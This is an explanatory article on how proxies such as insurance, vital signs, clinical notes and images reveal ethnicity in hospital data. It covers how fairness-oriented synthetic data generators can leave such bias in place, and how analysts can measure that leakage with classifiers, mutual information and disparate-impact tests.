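# Proxies for ethnicity in fairness-oriented generative models: how bias passes through them and how to test for it

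## Proxies, protected attributes and synthetic data

In research on algorithmic fairness, a proxy is a feature that is not itself sensitive but correlates so closely with a sensitive characteristic that a model can use it as a substitute. In a segregated city, for example, a postcode is a good guide to a resident's ethnicity. The sensitive characteristic, which should not disadvantage people, is called the protected attribute. It may be sex, age or disability, but most of the work on hospital data concerns ethnicity, which American records usually combine with race in a single field. Proxies are a particular problem for a newer technique that uses generative models to produce artificial data meant to be free of ethnic bias. Such a model may remove the association between ethnicity and a bad outcome but leave the association between postcode and that outcome.

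Discrimination by proxy is older than machine learning. Under the practice known as redlining, American lenders refused or limited their services in whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were poor or were people of colour, and they never had to ask an applicant's race. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) described redlining as one form of what they called redundant encoding, in which a decision-maker replaces an explicit test for group membership with another test that is in practice equivalent. Redundant encoding defeats "fairness through blindness", their term for ignoring the protected attribute. They added that the encoding can discriminate even if nobody knows about it. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) credit Pedreschi and colleagues (2008) and Barocas and Selbst (2016) with the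 same objection to ignoring the attribute. They count combinations of features, such as a browsing history, as proxies alongside single features.

### A hospital example

Much of the research uses MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The records can be arranged in a table with one row per patient and columns for ethnicity, type of insurance, age, vital signs and whether the patient died in hospital. *Bt-GAN* (Ramachandranpillai, Sikder and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 33,798 of these patients, of whom 71 percent were White, 8 percent Black and 3 percent Hispanic. Eight percent had Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, and 34 percent had private insurance.

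Ethnicity is the protected attribute, S, and death is the outcome to be predicted, Y. Insurance is a proxy, P, because it varies with income, and income differs between ethnic groups. Insurance may also be linked to death independently of ethnicity, if poorer patients arrive sicker.

Privacy law makes it hard for the hospital to share this table with outsiders. It can instead train a generative model, which learns how the columns relate and then draws new rows with the same patterns. These new rows, called synthetic data, resemble the patients as a group, but no row belongs to a real person. Bt-GAN, like many such systems, is a generative adversarial network. One neural network, the generator, turns random noise into rows, and a second tries to distinguish those rows from real ones. The two train against each other until the second can no longer reliably tell the difference. An outside team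 then trains another model, called the downstream model, on the synthetic rows to predict death and uses it on real patients.

A generator that faithfully reproduces its training data also reproduces the historical bias in it. A fairness-oriented generator is altered so that its data meets a chosen definition of fairness. *DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) argues for correcting bias when the data is generated, because people who build models on public data may not know that it is biased or how to correct it, whereas the body that releases the data can correct it once for all of them.

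### Why deleting the ethnicity column fails

One reason that deleting the ethnicity column before training fails is that the other columns jointly encode ethnicity, even when none of them does so noticeably alone. For example, the columns might be independent within each group and normally distributed, with means that differ between two groups by 0.2 standard deviations. Using one such column, a classifier would rank a random member of the higher group above a random member of the other 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This figure, written as a fraction, is the AUC, the usual measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. It rises to 76 percent with 25 columns and 92 percent with 100. For d columns whose means each differ by δ standard deviations, the AUC is Φ(δ√d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Columns in real tables carry overlapping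 information, so the AUC still rises as columns are added, but more slowly.

In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) paired 844 Black with 844 White intensive-care patients, matching them on age, gender, diagnosis at admission and severity of illness. They then used classifiers to predict recorded ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. The groups barely differed on any one sign (typical heart rates were 87 and 84 beats a minute), yet the best classifier reached an AUC of 0.74. Logistic regression, which uses only a weighted sum of the columns, reached 0.61, so a good part of the information lay in nonlinear relationships and combinations of signs. Some of the information came from fingertip oxygen sensors, because skin colour affects their readings. When the researchers used readings from an arterial line instead, the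 AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.60. But among patients with heart failure, the classifiers did little better than chance.

Free text is worse, since a reader may not notice that it reveals ethnicity. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, removed words that name race from MIMIC-III nursing notes. Their best classifier still distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.83, and with 0.78 on notes from a New York hospital, while 42 physicians could not do so from the same redacted notes. Some of the remaining clues reflected real differences in illness, such as diabetes and sickle-cell anaemia. Others looked more like differences in care. Mentions of bruising and paleness, for example, pointed strongly to White patients, though nurses should record these signs for everyone. In a simulation, models trained on the redacted notes reproduced biased treatment decisions.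 Liao and Voldman (2024), in *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)*, predicted self-reported race from hospital time series with an AUC of up to 0.810, and found that the internal representations of models trained for other tasks also revealed such personal information.

Deleting a protected attribute also removes the means of checking for disparities. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained two versions of a model on about 376,000 emergency visits to the same Boston hospital, one with race among its inputs and one without. Overall performance was almost identical, with AUCs of 0.839 and 0.838. But the version without race identified 65 percent of admitted White patients, 54 percent of admitted Black patients and 49 percent of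 admitted Hispanic patients. The researchers could measure this gap only because they had data on race. It does not prove bias, because the hospital admitted White patients far more often, and a single cut-off then tends to favour them.

The same experiment also supports leaving race out of a model's *inputs*. When the researchers added it, the share of admitted patients whom the model identified fell to 43 percent for Black and 39 percent for Hispanic patients. They suggest that race may be more useful for auditing than for prediction. This seems right, since the column can be withheld from the predictor, if that helps, and still kept in the data. There is a further reason to keep it when training a generator, because a training procedure cannot penalise dependence on a column it does not have. *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data* (Tiwald, Ebert and Soukup, 2021) points out that the sensitive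 column lets a designer enforce fairness.

### Three definitions of fairness

Ŷ denotes the downstream model's prediction, which is 1 when positive (in the example, a predicted death), and X denotes all the columns the model could use except ethnicity.

Fairness through unawareness means that the model makes no direct use of the protected attribute:

Ŷ = f(X), where X excludes S.

Van Breugel and colleagues connect this criterion to the legal idea of direct discrimination. Deleting the protected attribute satisfies the criterion but still allows any amount of discrimination by proxy.

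Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, asks that positive predictions be equally frequent in every group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = b) for all groups a and b.

The parity gap is the difference between the two sides of the formula. Replacing Ŷ with Y tests a dataset instead of a model. Demographic parity rules out discrimination by proxy because it prohibits a gap whatever its cause, but Dwork and colleagues showed that it can hold while individuals fare very badly. For example, a hospital could mark equal shares of Black and White patients for extra monitoring but choose the sickest in one group and pick at random in the other.

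Conditional fairness lies between the two. Groups may differ, but only through a set of admissible features R, those that someone has judged to be legitimate grounds for a difference:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | R = r, S = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | R = r, S = b) for all r, a and b.

The standard illustration is a university that rejects women more often than men overall because more women apply to the competitive courses; among applicants to the same course, the difference disappears. As van Breugel and colleagues observe, this definition includes the other two as special cases. If R is empty, it becomes demographic parity, and if R holds every feature except the protected attribute, it becomes fairness through unawareness. Most of the disagreement about bias in medical data is about which features belong in R.

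### Correlation and mutual information

All of this needs a measure of how closely two columns go together. Imagine 1,000 patients, 200 of them Black and 800 White, and suppose that 100 of the Black patients and 80 of the White patients have Medicaid. Let S = 1 for Black patients and P = 1 for Medicaid. The correlation between two yes/no columns is

r = [Pr(S=1, P=1) − Pr(S=1)·Pr(P=1)] / √[Pr(S=1)·Pr(S=0)·Pr(P=1)·Pr(P=0)].

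The numerator is how often the two occur together minus how often they would by chance, or 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.064. Dividing by the denominator gives r = 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. For two yes/no columns, zero correlation does mean independence, because if one cell of the two-by-two table has its chance value, the row and column totals force the other three to have theirs.

This guarantee fails when a variable has more than two values. Suppose the hospital gives each patient an urgency score of 1, 2 or 3, every White patient scores 2, and half the Black patients score 1 and half score 3. The average is 2 in both groups and the correlation between score and ethnicity is zero, yet the score identifies every patient's ethnicity. Correlation measures only straight-line relationships, and the relationship here is not a straight line. Ethnicity also usually has more than two values, and if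 an analyst numbers the groups from 1 to 5, the correlation will depend on the arbitrary order of the numbering.

Mutual information does not have this blind spot, which is why Ramachandranpillai and colleagues built their generator around it. It is the average, over all combinations of values, of how far the joint frequency departs from chance:

I(S; P) = Σ Pr(s, p) · log₂ [Pr(s, p) / (Pr(s)·Pr(p))].

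Mutual information is zero exactly when the two columns are independent, however many values they take, so demographic parity is the same condition as I(Ŷ; S) = 0. In the insurance example it is about 0.10 bits, out of the 0.72 bits needed to specify a patient's ethnicity. For the urgency score it is the full 0.72. This maximum depends on the size of the groups and is lower when one of them is small, so a strong proxy can still have low mutual information. Measuring one column at a time is not enough, because two yes/no columns can each be independent of ethnicity and still determine it together, if one group consists of the people for whom they agree and the other of those for whom they differ. Tests for leaked ethnicity therefore train a classifier to predict it from all the columns at once.

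### The three links

There are three links among ethnicity, proxy and outcome: ethnicity to proxy, proxy to outcome, and ethnicity to outcome. A generator that aims at demographic parity tries to weaken the link between ethnicity and outcome, but that aim does not specify what happens to the other two.

The answer matters because a generator can close a gap between groups in several ways. Suppose that, among the same 1,000 patients, 20 percent of those on Medicaid die and 10 percent of the rest, whatever their ethnicity. Then 15 percent of Black patients die and 11 percent of White patients, and the 4-point gap is due entirely to insurance. A generator can close that gap in its synthetic data by making the risk of death the same regardless of insurance, or by making Medicaid equally common in both groups. It can also leave insurance unchanged and lower every Black patient's risk by 4 points.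 The table shows the effect of each choice on a downstream model that uses only insurance and is applied to the real patients. All figures are differences in percentage points.

| Data on which the downstream model trains | Ethnicity–Medicaid | Medicaid–death | Ethnicity–death | Gap in predicted risk, real patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 40 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Synthetic, insurance unrelated to death | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
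| Synthetic, insurance unrelated to ethnicity | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Synthetic, Black patients' risk lowered by 4 points | 40 | 8.3 | 0 | 3.3 |

All three synthetic datasets satisfy demographic parity perfectly, but models trained on two of them keep most or all of the original gap. In one, the generator removed the link between insurance and ethnicity, but the downstream model still learned to associate Medicaid with higher risk, and Medicaid is still correlated with ethnicity among real patients. In the other, the generator lowered Black patients' risk, but the correction depended on the ethnicity column, which the downstream model did not use. This is why van Breugel and colleagues define the fairness of synthetic data by how the best model trained on it behaves on the *real* distribution. They note that if fairness were judged on the synthetic data alone, any dataset could be made fair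 by deleting the protected attribute or filling it in at random.

Two groups have tested the three links by adding an artificial proxy, a column generated from the protected attribute, to a dataset. Tiwald and colleagues did this for sex in census data on income, and Ramachandranpillai and colleagues for ethnicity and death in MIMIC-III. Both groups reported a weaker form of the pattern in the safest synthetic dataset in the table. The proxy remained as strongly correlated with the protected attribute as before, while both columns became less correlated with the outcome. The artificial proxy, however, carries no information of its own about income or death, so nothing useful is lost when its link to the outcome weakens. Insurance may carry real information about how ill a patient is, and a generator that weakens its link with death may discard that information along with the bias.

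## Measuring how well other features reveal ethnicity

In the hospital example, insurance is a proxy because half of the Black patients and a tenth of the White patients have Medicaid. Real tables don't come with such figures, and the columns that reveal ethnicity best may be unexpected. Anyone who builds or judges a fairness-oriented dataset therefore has to measure how well its columns reveal ethnicity, first in the real records and then, by the same method, in the synthetic ones. The analyst first measures how strongly each column is associated with ethnicity, then trains an ethnicity classifier to predict a patient's ethnicity from all the other columns together. How well it predicts the ethnicity of patients left out of its training is a measure of the table's leakage.

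### One column at a time

For a yes/no column, the analyst can compare the share of "yes" values in each ethnic group. For a numerical column, the analyst can compare the groups using the AUC. Mutual information suits a column with many categories, such as a diagnosis code.

A column's usefulness as a proxy for ethnicity depends on how much it differs between groups, and in a large table even a small difference can be statistically significant. *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias* (Parsons, Girwar and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing groups column by column as the first step in examining health records. Among 112,872 patients of Dutch general practices, 16.2 percent of whom had a non-Western migration background, this comparison showed significant differences in both socioeconomic status and diagnoses. With groups of that size, a difference of 0.8 percentage points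 in a column that is true for half the patients would be significant by the usual test.

The strength of a proxy also varies from place to place. *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types* (Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2025) reports insurance by race for X-rays of patients under 65 from two hospital systems. Private insurance covered 43.5 percent of White and 27.1 percent of Black patients in the Boston training data, compared with 57.8 and 24.6 percent at Stanford. Guessing "White" for private and "Black" for public insurance would be right for 58 percent of patients in Boston and 67 percent at Stanford, weighting the two groups equally. A published figure for a proxy's strength is therefore no substitute for measuring it in the dataset being used.

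Some columns reflect several characteristics at once. Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for people over 65, indicates age more than income. In the data used by *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), patients aged 60 or older accounted for 81 percent of X-rays under Medicare, compared with 28 percent under Medicaid and 32 percent under private insurance. Within a hospital, most differences in model performance between insurance groups were no longer statistically significant when patients were compared within age bands. Ethnic groups in a hospital may also differ in age, so it is worth measuring the link between insurance and ethnicity within age bands as well as overall.

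Errors in the records can also make a proxy look weaker than it is. Language is a proxy for ethnicity, but hospitals do not record it reliably. *Accuracy of preferred language data in a multi-hospital electronic health record* compared the records of 323 hospital patients in Toronto with the language they said they preferred for their care. The record identified only 69 percent of those who preferred a language other than English, and it was right for 97 percent of those who preferred English. Suppose that 60 percent of one ethnic group and 20 percent of another prefer a language other than English. With these error rates in both groups, the recorded shares would be 43 and 16 percent, and the difference would shrink from 40 points to 26. Other columns, such as free-text notes, may still contain the missing information.

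### Unequal groups

Correlation depends on the sizes of the groups as well as on the strength of the proxy. Take a feature that is true for 95 percent of Black patients and 5 percent of White patients. If the groups are equally large, its correlation with ethnicity is 0.90. The MIMIC-III cohort of Ramachandranpillai and colleagues, however, has 8 Black and 71 White patients in every 100. Of those 79 patients, 7.6 Black and 3.55 White patients would have the feature, so only 68 percent of the people who have it are Black. The correlation falls to

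r = (0.95 − 0.05) · √[π(1 − π) / q(1 − q)] = 0.90 · √(0.091 / 0.121) = 0.78,

where π is the Black share of the two groups (0.101) and q is the share of patients with the feature (0.141).

| | Equal groups | 8 Black to 71 White |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ethnicity | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Black share of patients with the feature | 95% | 68% |
| Mutual information, in bits (maximum possible) | 0.71 (1.00) | 0.30 (0.47) |
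| Accuracy of always guessing "White" | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy of guessing from the feature | 95% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy of guessing from the feature | 95% | 95% |

The proxy is equally strong in both columns of the table. Generating equal numbers of Black and White patients would raise the correlation from 0.78 to 0.90 without changing how often either group has the feature, so a reader who compared only the correlations would wrongly conclude that the proxy had become stronger.

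Plain accuracy misleads in a different way. A model that labels every patient White is right 90 percent of the time in this cohort and has learned nothing. Balanced accuracy avoids the problem by taking the share of Black patients whom the classifier identifies correctly and the share of White patients whom it identifies correctly, and averaging the two. The balanced error rate is one minus this figure:

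BER = ½ · [Pr(guess White | Black) + Pr(guess Black | White)].

Neither balanced accuracy nor the AUC depends on group sizes, and a classifier that has learned nothing scores 50 percent on both. The AUC does not require a cut-off, but balanced accuracy is easier to interpret. For the vital signs that Velichkovska and colleagues studied, an AUC of 0.74 corresponded to a correct guess for about two patients in three.

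### All the columns together

The classifier should have every column that a user of the dataset would have, except ethnicity and row identifiers. The 33,798 patients in the Bt-GAN cohort had 42,276 intensive-care stays between them, so the analyst has to split the data into training and test sets by patient. If one patient's stays appear in both sets, the classifier can do well by recognising the patient. The two ethnic groups should have equal total weight in training, because otherwise the classifier can reduce its errors by neglecting the smaller group.

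Measured leakage also depends on how the groups are defined. Adam and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to predict race from MIMIC notes that reached an AUC of only 0.62, compared with their own 0.83. They attribute the lower figure to that study's putting all patients who were not White in one category. An analyst who finds little leakage for "White versus other" should therefore repeat the test for each group separately.

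Using several kinds of classifier also helps, because detection methods can disagree. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for finding demographic information in the internal representations of medical-imaging models, compares 13 such methods. In a test on Stanford X-rays of patients with similar diagnoses, an average of 6.3 of the 13 methods detected race. However, three of them detected it every time, and without those the average was 3.3 out of 10. Shuffling the attribute labels exposes such methods, because any method that still finds a signal is responding to something other than the attribute. When Chen and colleagues randomly reassigned insurance types to their images and retrained the same models, the AUCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.51.

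The analyst trains a new classifier on rows from the synthetic table and tests it on other synthetic rows and on real patients. The first test measures whether the table's other columns still predict ethnicity. The second measures whether someone could use the synthetic table to guess the ethnicity of real people. The results can differ, for example if the generator has produced a pattern that does not exist in real patients.

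### From leakage to disparate impact

The balanced error rate is also linked to law. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, an apparently neutral selection process can be unlawful if its results differ widely between groups, regardless of intent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, uses the rule of thumb that a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the majority's. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) proved in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* that any decision that breaks this rule can serve as a classifier for the protected attribute.

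The proof is short. Suppose a hospital offers extra monitoring to a share β of its Black patients and a share m of its White patients, and breaks the 80 percent rule, so that m is at least 1.25β. Now use the offer to guess ethnicity: "White" for a patient who gets the offer and "Black" for one who does not. This guess is wrong for a share β of Black patients and 1 − m of White patients, so

BER = ½ · (β + 1 − m) ≤ ½ · (β + 1 − 1.25β) = ½ − β/8.

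So if no classifier can bring the balanced error down to ½ − β/8, then no rule that relies on the same columns and selects at least a share β of Black patients can have disparate impact. Feldman and colleagues call this certifying the data. Conversely, if a classifier is accurate enough, selecting everyone it labels White is a discriminatory rule. Nobody has to use such a rule, so leakage shows only that discrimination by proxy is possible.

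They tried the procedure on records of a firefighters' promotion exam, German credit data and the Adult census data, each in 21 versions ranging from unaltered to fully adjusted to hide the protected attribute. None of the certified versions led to disparate impact with any of the three kinds of classifier they used. They also observed that a better classifier makes a more sensitive detector, so advances in machine learning also help auditors.

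The certificate is hard to obtain, particularly for rare decisions. If the hospital offers monitoring to half of its Black patients, the best classifier's balanced accuracy must be below 56.25 percent. If it offers monitoring to 10 percent, the limit is 51.25 percent. Feldman and colleagues note that a company could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group and hiring few of them, which lowers β and makes discrimination harder to detect. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves the limiting case, in which a rule can have disparate impact with a balanced error as high as 50 percent. For example, a rule that selects 1 percent of White patients and no Black patients has disparate impact, but its balanced error as a guess at ethnicity is 49.5 percent.

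A certificate for a synthetic table covers only decisions about synthetic patients. The earlier table, whose generator made Medicaid equally common in both groups, would be certified even though the downstream model trained on it kept the whole gap among real patients.

### When a low score means little

A classifier's score is a lower bound on leakage, because a better classifier might detect more. This matters most after debiasing, when a generator may have learned to hide the protected attribute from one particular classifier. Some generators are trained against an adversary, a second network that learns to predict the attribute while the generator learns to prevent it. Even if the adversary's accuracy falls to chance, another classifier may still be able to predict the attribute.

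Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that an adversary's score during training is an unreliable measure of how much demographic information remains. They trained networks to predict a property of Twitter posts, such as sentiment, while an adversary was trained to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the network's internal representation. The groups were equally large, so chance was 50 percent, and the adversary ended up at about that level. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same representations. It reached between 56.0 and 63.1 percent, depending on the task and attribute, compared with 59.4 to 71.5 percent when the network had been trained without an adversary. The adversarial training had therefore removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's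 own score suggested. Using larger adversaries, or several at once, removed more of it but not all. Reports should therefore give the score of a new classifier trained after the generator is finished, never the score of one that took part in the training.

The type of classifier also matters. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the part of each X-ray's numerical representation that a linear regression on race could predict. A small neural network could still distinguish Black from White patients from what remained, with an AUC of 0.91.

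Estimates of mutual information have the same weakness. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues estimate it with a neural network during training, using the fact that for every function T,

I(W; S) ≥ E[T(w, s)] − log E′[exp T(w, s)],

where W stands for the generated columns, E is the average over actual rows and E′ the average after shuffling ethnicity among the rows. The network searches for the T that makes the right-hand side as large as possible. If it finds a poor one, the estimate is too low, and a T that is zero everywhere gives an estimate of zero for any data at all. In the earlier example, where only the combination of two yes/no columns reveals ethnicity, the true mutual information is 1 bit if the groups are equal. But any T that merely adds up a separate term for each column gives an estimate of zero or less.

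Ramachandranpillai and colleagues argue that their method is better than an adversary because the estimator does not compete with the generator, so they can train it to convergence in every round. This answers the worry that an adversary may fall behind, but the estimator may still be too weak to detect some dependence. It is a small network with at most eight units in a layer, and convergence only means that it has found the best T it can represent. The estimate can also be too high if the network fits chance patterns in its finite training sample. The analyst should therefore calculate the estimate on held-out rows and follow up a low value with a strong classifier, because a low value does not prove independence.

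Small groups limit what any of these tests can show. The Bt-GAN study held out 5,070 patients, of whom about 400 were Black and 3,600 White. Near chance level, the standard error of the balanced accuracy is

½ · √(0.25/400 + 0.25/3,600) ≈ 1.3 percentage points,

so a table with no leakage could easily score anywhere from 47 to 53 percent. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the Black patients. For Hispanic patients, who make up 3 percent of the cohort, the standard error is about 2.1 points. An analyst with such a sample could not certify the data for a decision that selects 10 percent of Black patients, since the limit of 51.25 percent lies well inside the margin of error. Cross-validation helps, because it rotates the held-out part until every patient has served in it once. With the whole cohort, the standard error falls to about half a point.

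### Hidden proxies in health data

Studies of health records have found ethnicity in many unexpected places, and clinical notes are the best documented case. When Adam and colleagues removed the words that name race and the 25 most predictive words for each group, a classifier still had an AUC of 0.73, which suggests that the information lies in the text as a whole. Some clues concerned religion or origin. At the New York hospital, "Baptist" and "Bible" pointed to Black patients, and "kosher", "Hebrew" and "Russian" to White patients. The 42 physicians who read the redacted notes were right 54 percent of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. Those who said they had some idea did worse than average, so an expert's review of the columns cannot replace the classifier.

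Adam and colleagues simulated biased treatment using real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients. They invented a treatment that doctors gave to Black patients less often, although the need was the same. When the gap in treatment was 10 percentage points, a model trained on the redacted notes recommended the treatment to Black patients about 3 points less often. When the gap was 30 points, the model's gap was nearly 10. The model reproduced about one-third of the original gap, which agrees with a simple calculation. If past treatment depended on ethnicity but not on anything else in the notes, a well-trained model's average predictions differ between the groups by R² times the original gap, where R² is the share of the variation in ethnicity that the notes explain. For two equal groups and normally distributed scores, an AUC of 0.83 corresponds to an R² of about 0.33. The agreement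 is only rough because the formula is for predicted probabilities and the simulation measured recommendations.

Generated text carries the same clues. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) used language models to summarise hospital stays and then tried to infer the patients' race from the summaries. A classifier based only on word frequencies did better than chance, although summaries from most methods seldom mentioned race. The paper identifies illnesses, social history, medicines and patterns of care as the likely clues. A classifier trained on the reference summaries also picked up these clues, so they were already in the source material.

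Diagnoses alone can also reveal information about ethnicity. Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky (2017), in *RIDDLE*, trained neural networks to fill in missing race and ethnicity from patients' disease histories. They offer several explanations: differences in occupation, access to preventive care, diet and other habits, and genetic background. Only some of these would be poor reasons for predicted risk to differ.

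Surprisingly, medical images also reveal race. *Reading Race* (2021) showed that standard networks can predict self-reported race from several types of medical image, even after cropping or the addition of noise, although clinical experts cannot. Kim and colleagues tested six newer foundation models, which are large networks trained for general purposes, on more than 180,000 chest X-rays from the Boston hospital. None of the models had trained on those images. A linear classifier applied to each model's internal representation distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.90. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a model with three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience, on 480 X-rays and found that the model identified sex, age and race better than they did. A hospital that adds such representations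 to a table as numerical columns also adds information about ethnicity, though Kim and colleagues found that the linear part of this information made almost no difference to the models' diagnoses.

A chest X-ray can reveal a patient's type of insurance. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) reported that a network could tell whether a patient had Medicaid with an AUC of 0.70, but its attention to joints and the edges of bones suggested that it was really estimating age. To try to rule this out, Chen and colleagues used only frontal X-rays of patients under 65 that radiologists' reports had labelled as normal, 36,255 of them from Boston. Their best network still distinguished public from private insurance with an AUC of 0.70. Age band, race and sex together gave no more than 0.59, and the network still reached 0.695 when trained on White patients alone, so race explains little of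 the result. Blacking out any one-ninth of the image hardly changed the performance of the network they used for that test. They suspect that the networks detect physical traces of living conditions, though differences in equipment or care could also contribute. Deleting the insurance column from a dataset would therefore leave information about insurance in the images, and insurance in turn reveals something about ethnicity.

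The vital-signs study shows how hard it can be to find the source of leakage. When Velichkovska and colleagues matched patients exactly on age, the AUC was 0.78, no lower than before. How often staff took measurements predicted ethnicity with an AUC of only 0.57. Using only readings from inside an artery for both blood pressure and oxygen still gave 0.64. The results also varied more with smaller groups. The standard deviation across repeated tests was 0.03 for the best classifier with 844 patients in each group, and as high as 0.084 with 222.

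### When nobody recorded ethnicity

All these measurements require a recorded ethnicity, and American health records often lack one. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) describes research on 56 health-care institutions that used ten different schemes for recording race and ethnicity. Many entries were missing, particularly for Hispanic patients, and other research has found that the category recorded for the same patient can change over time. Race can also be recorded late, and *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied* (2025) measures the delay in days from a patient's first opportunity to report it. An analyst who extracts the data early will therefore miss entries that are added later.

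Where the field is empty, analysts in the United States often infer ethnicity from surname and address. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two sources of census data:

Pr(S = s | surname, place) ∝ Pr(S = s | surname) · Pr(place | S = s).

Suppose that 30 percent of the people with a certain surname are Black and 70 percent are White, and that a neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate in the neighbourhood gives 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 for Black and 0.70 × 1 = 0.7 for White, so a person with that surname in that neighbourhood has a 1.2 / 1.9 = 63 percent probability of being Black. The calculation assumes that surname and place are unrelated within each ethnic group. Several recent projects try to improve on this method. *STRATA* (2025) is a model of this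 kind for lending and housing, *ℓBISG* (2026) uses separate lists of names for each group, and *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) uses the numerical representations of text that language models produce. Outside users of a de-identified database such as MIMIC-III have no names or addresses, so only the hospital could make the inference, before it releases the data.

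Errors in inferred ethnicity carry over into the results of any audit that relies on it. Suppose the inference is right for 95 percent of Black patients and 95 percent of White patients, and the groups have the sizes of the Bt-GAN cohort. As in the earlier calculation, only 68 percent of the patients labelled Black are Black. If 15 percent of Black and 11 percent of White patients die, the audit will find rates of 13.7 and 11.0 percent, a gap of 2.7 points instead of 4. This assumes that errors are unrelated to the outcome, which may not be true. For example, Black patients are easier to identify by address if they live in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If those patients are also poorer and sicker than other Black patients, the audit may exaggerate the gap.

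An analyst can also use the probabilities as weights, counting the person above as 63 percent Black and 37 percent White rather than assigning them to one group. This gives the right answer if people with the same surname and address have the same risk whatever their ethnicity. But if a hospital treats its Black patients worse than White patients with the same surname from the same street, the weighted estimate recovers only a fraction of the difference. That fraction is again R², this time the share of the variation in ethnicity that surname and address explain. The method therefore detects disparities between neighbourhoods better than unequal treatment of people who live near each other.

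*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) partly remedies this by adding other features to the inference, including the outcome. In its mortgage data, loan denial was highly correlated with being Black, so denial helps to predict race. The method feeds the surname-and-address probabilities, the other features and the outcome into a second model. With the outcome included, the weighted estimate no longer depends on neighbours having equal risk. The method needs a supplementary dataset in which ethnicity is known and relates to the outcome in the same way as among the people under audit. Otherwise the audit partly reproduces the disparity in the supplementary data. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) addresses the related problem in audits that use regression.

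A fairness-oriented generator trained on inferred ethnicity labels removes the dependence on inferred ethnicity but may leave some dependence on the patients' real ethnicity. An audit that uses the same labels could not detect what remains, so at least the test group's ethnicity labels should be self-reported.

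## Deciding which routes from ethnicity to the outcome count as bias

If a classifier predicts ethnicity from the other columns with a high AUC, those columns reveal ethnicity, but this does not prove that anyone was treated unfairly. An inherited illness and a redlined neighbourhood can both make a column predictive of ethnicity. Before choosing which associations a generator should remove, its designer needs to work out how ethnicity and the outcome come to be linked and judge which of those links are acceptable. Researchers usually represent these links in a causal graph.

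### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph has a point for every variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly influences the second. The arrows may not form a loop. A route, or "directed path" in the literature, is a chain of arrows that all point in the same direction. The analyst draws the arrows from knowledge of the setting. Leaving an arrow out is usually a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it means there is no direct influence at all.

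Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, contrast two routes that van Breugel and colleagues had used as illustrations. The route from race through postcode to a loan is redlining, while the route from education through a résumé to a job is worth keeping. Both kinds fit into one graph of an employer who screens applicants:

- Ethnicity → job offer. The employer treats applicants differently because of their ethnicity.
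- Ethnicity → postcode → job offer. Segregation affects where people live, and the employer prefers some neighbourhoods.
- Ethnicity → education → résumé → job offer. Ethnic groups differ in their access to education, which shapes their résumés, and the employer chooses by résumé.

An arrow out of ethnicity in a causal graph summarizes a good deal of history, and some researchers doubt that ethnicity can be called a cause, since nobody can change a person's ethnicity in an experiment. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, partly avoid this difficulty by asking about the effects of proxies instead. A researcher can change the name or address on an application and see whether the outcome changes.

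Ethnicity can also be associated with an outcome when no causal route leads from one to the other. If a hospital's Black patients are younger on average because of who moved to the city and when, then ethnicity and age are associated although neither causes the other. Age affects the risk of death, so ethnicity is also associated with death in that hospital. This kind of association is called confounded or spurious.

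### The routes that each definition forbids

Each of the three definitions of fairness forbids a different set of links. In the table, the résumé is the only admissible feature.

| Link between ethnicity and job offer | Unawareness | Demographic parity | Conditional fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Through postcode | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Through education and résumé | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
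| Confounded, by way of age | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |

The last row depends on how strictly one reads the definitions. Van Breugel and colleagues point out that some researchers define fairness by directed routes alone, a milder requirement because it allows associations that arise in other ways. Golob and colleagues describe their cuts in terms of directed routes, and a gap due to age could remain after such a cut.

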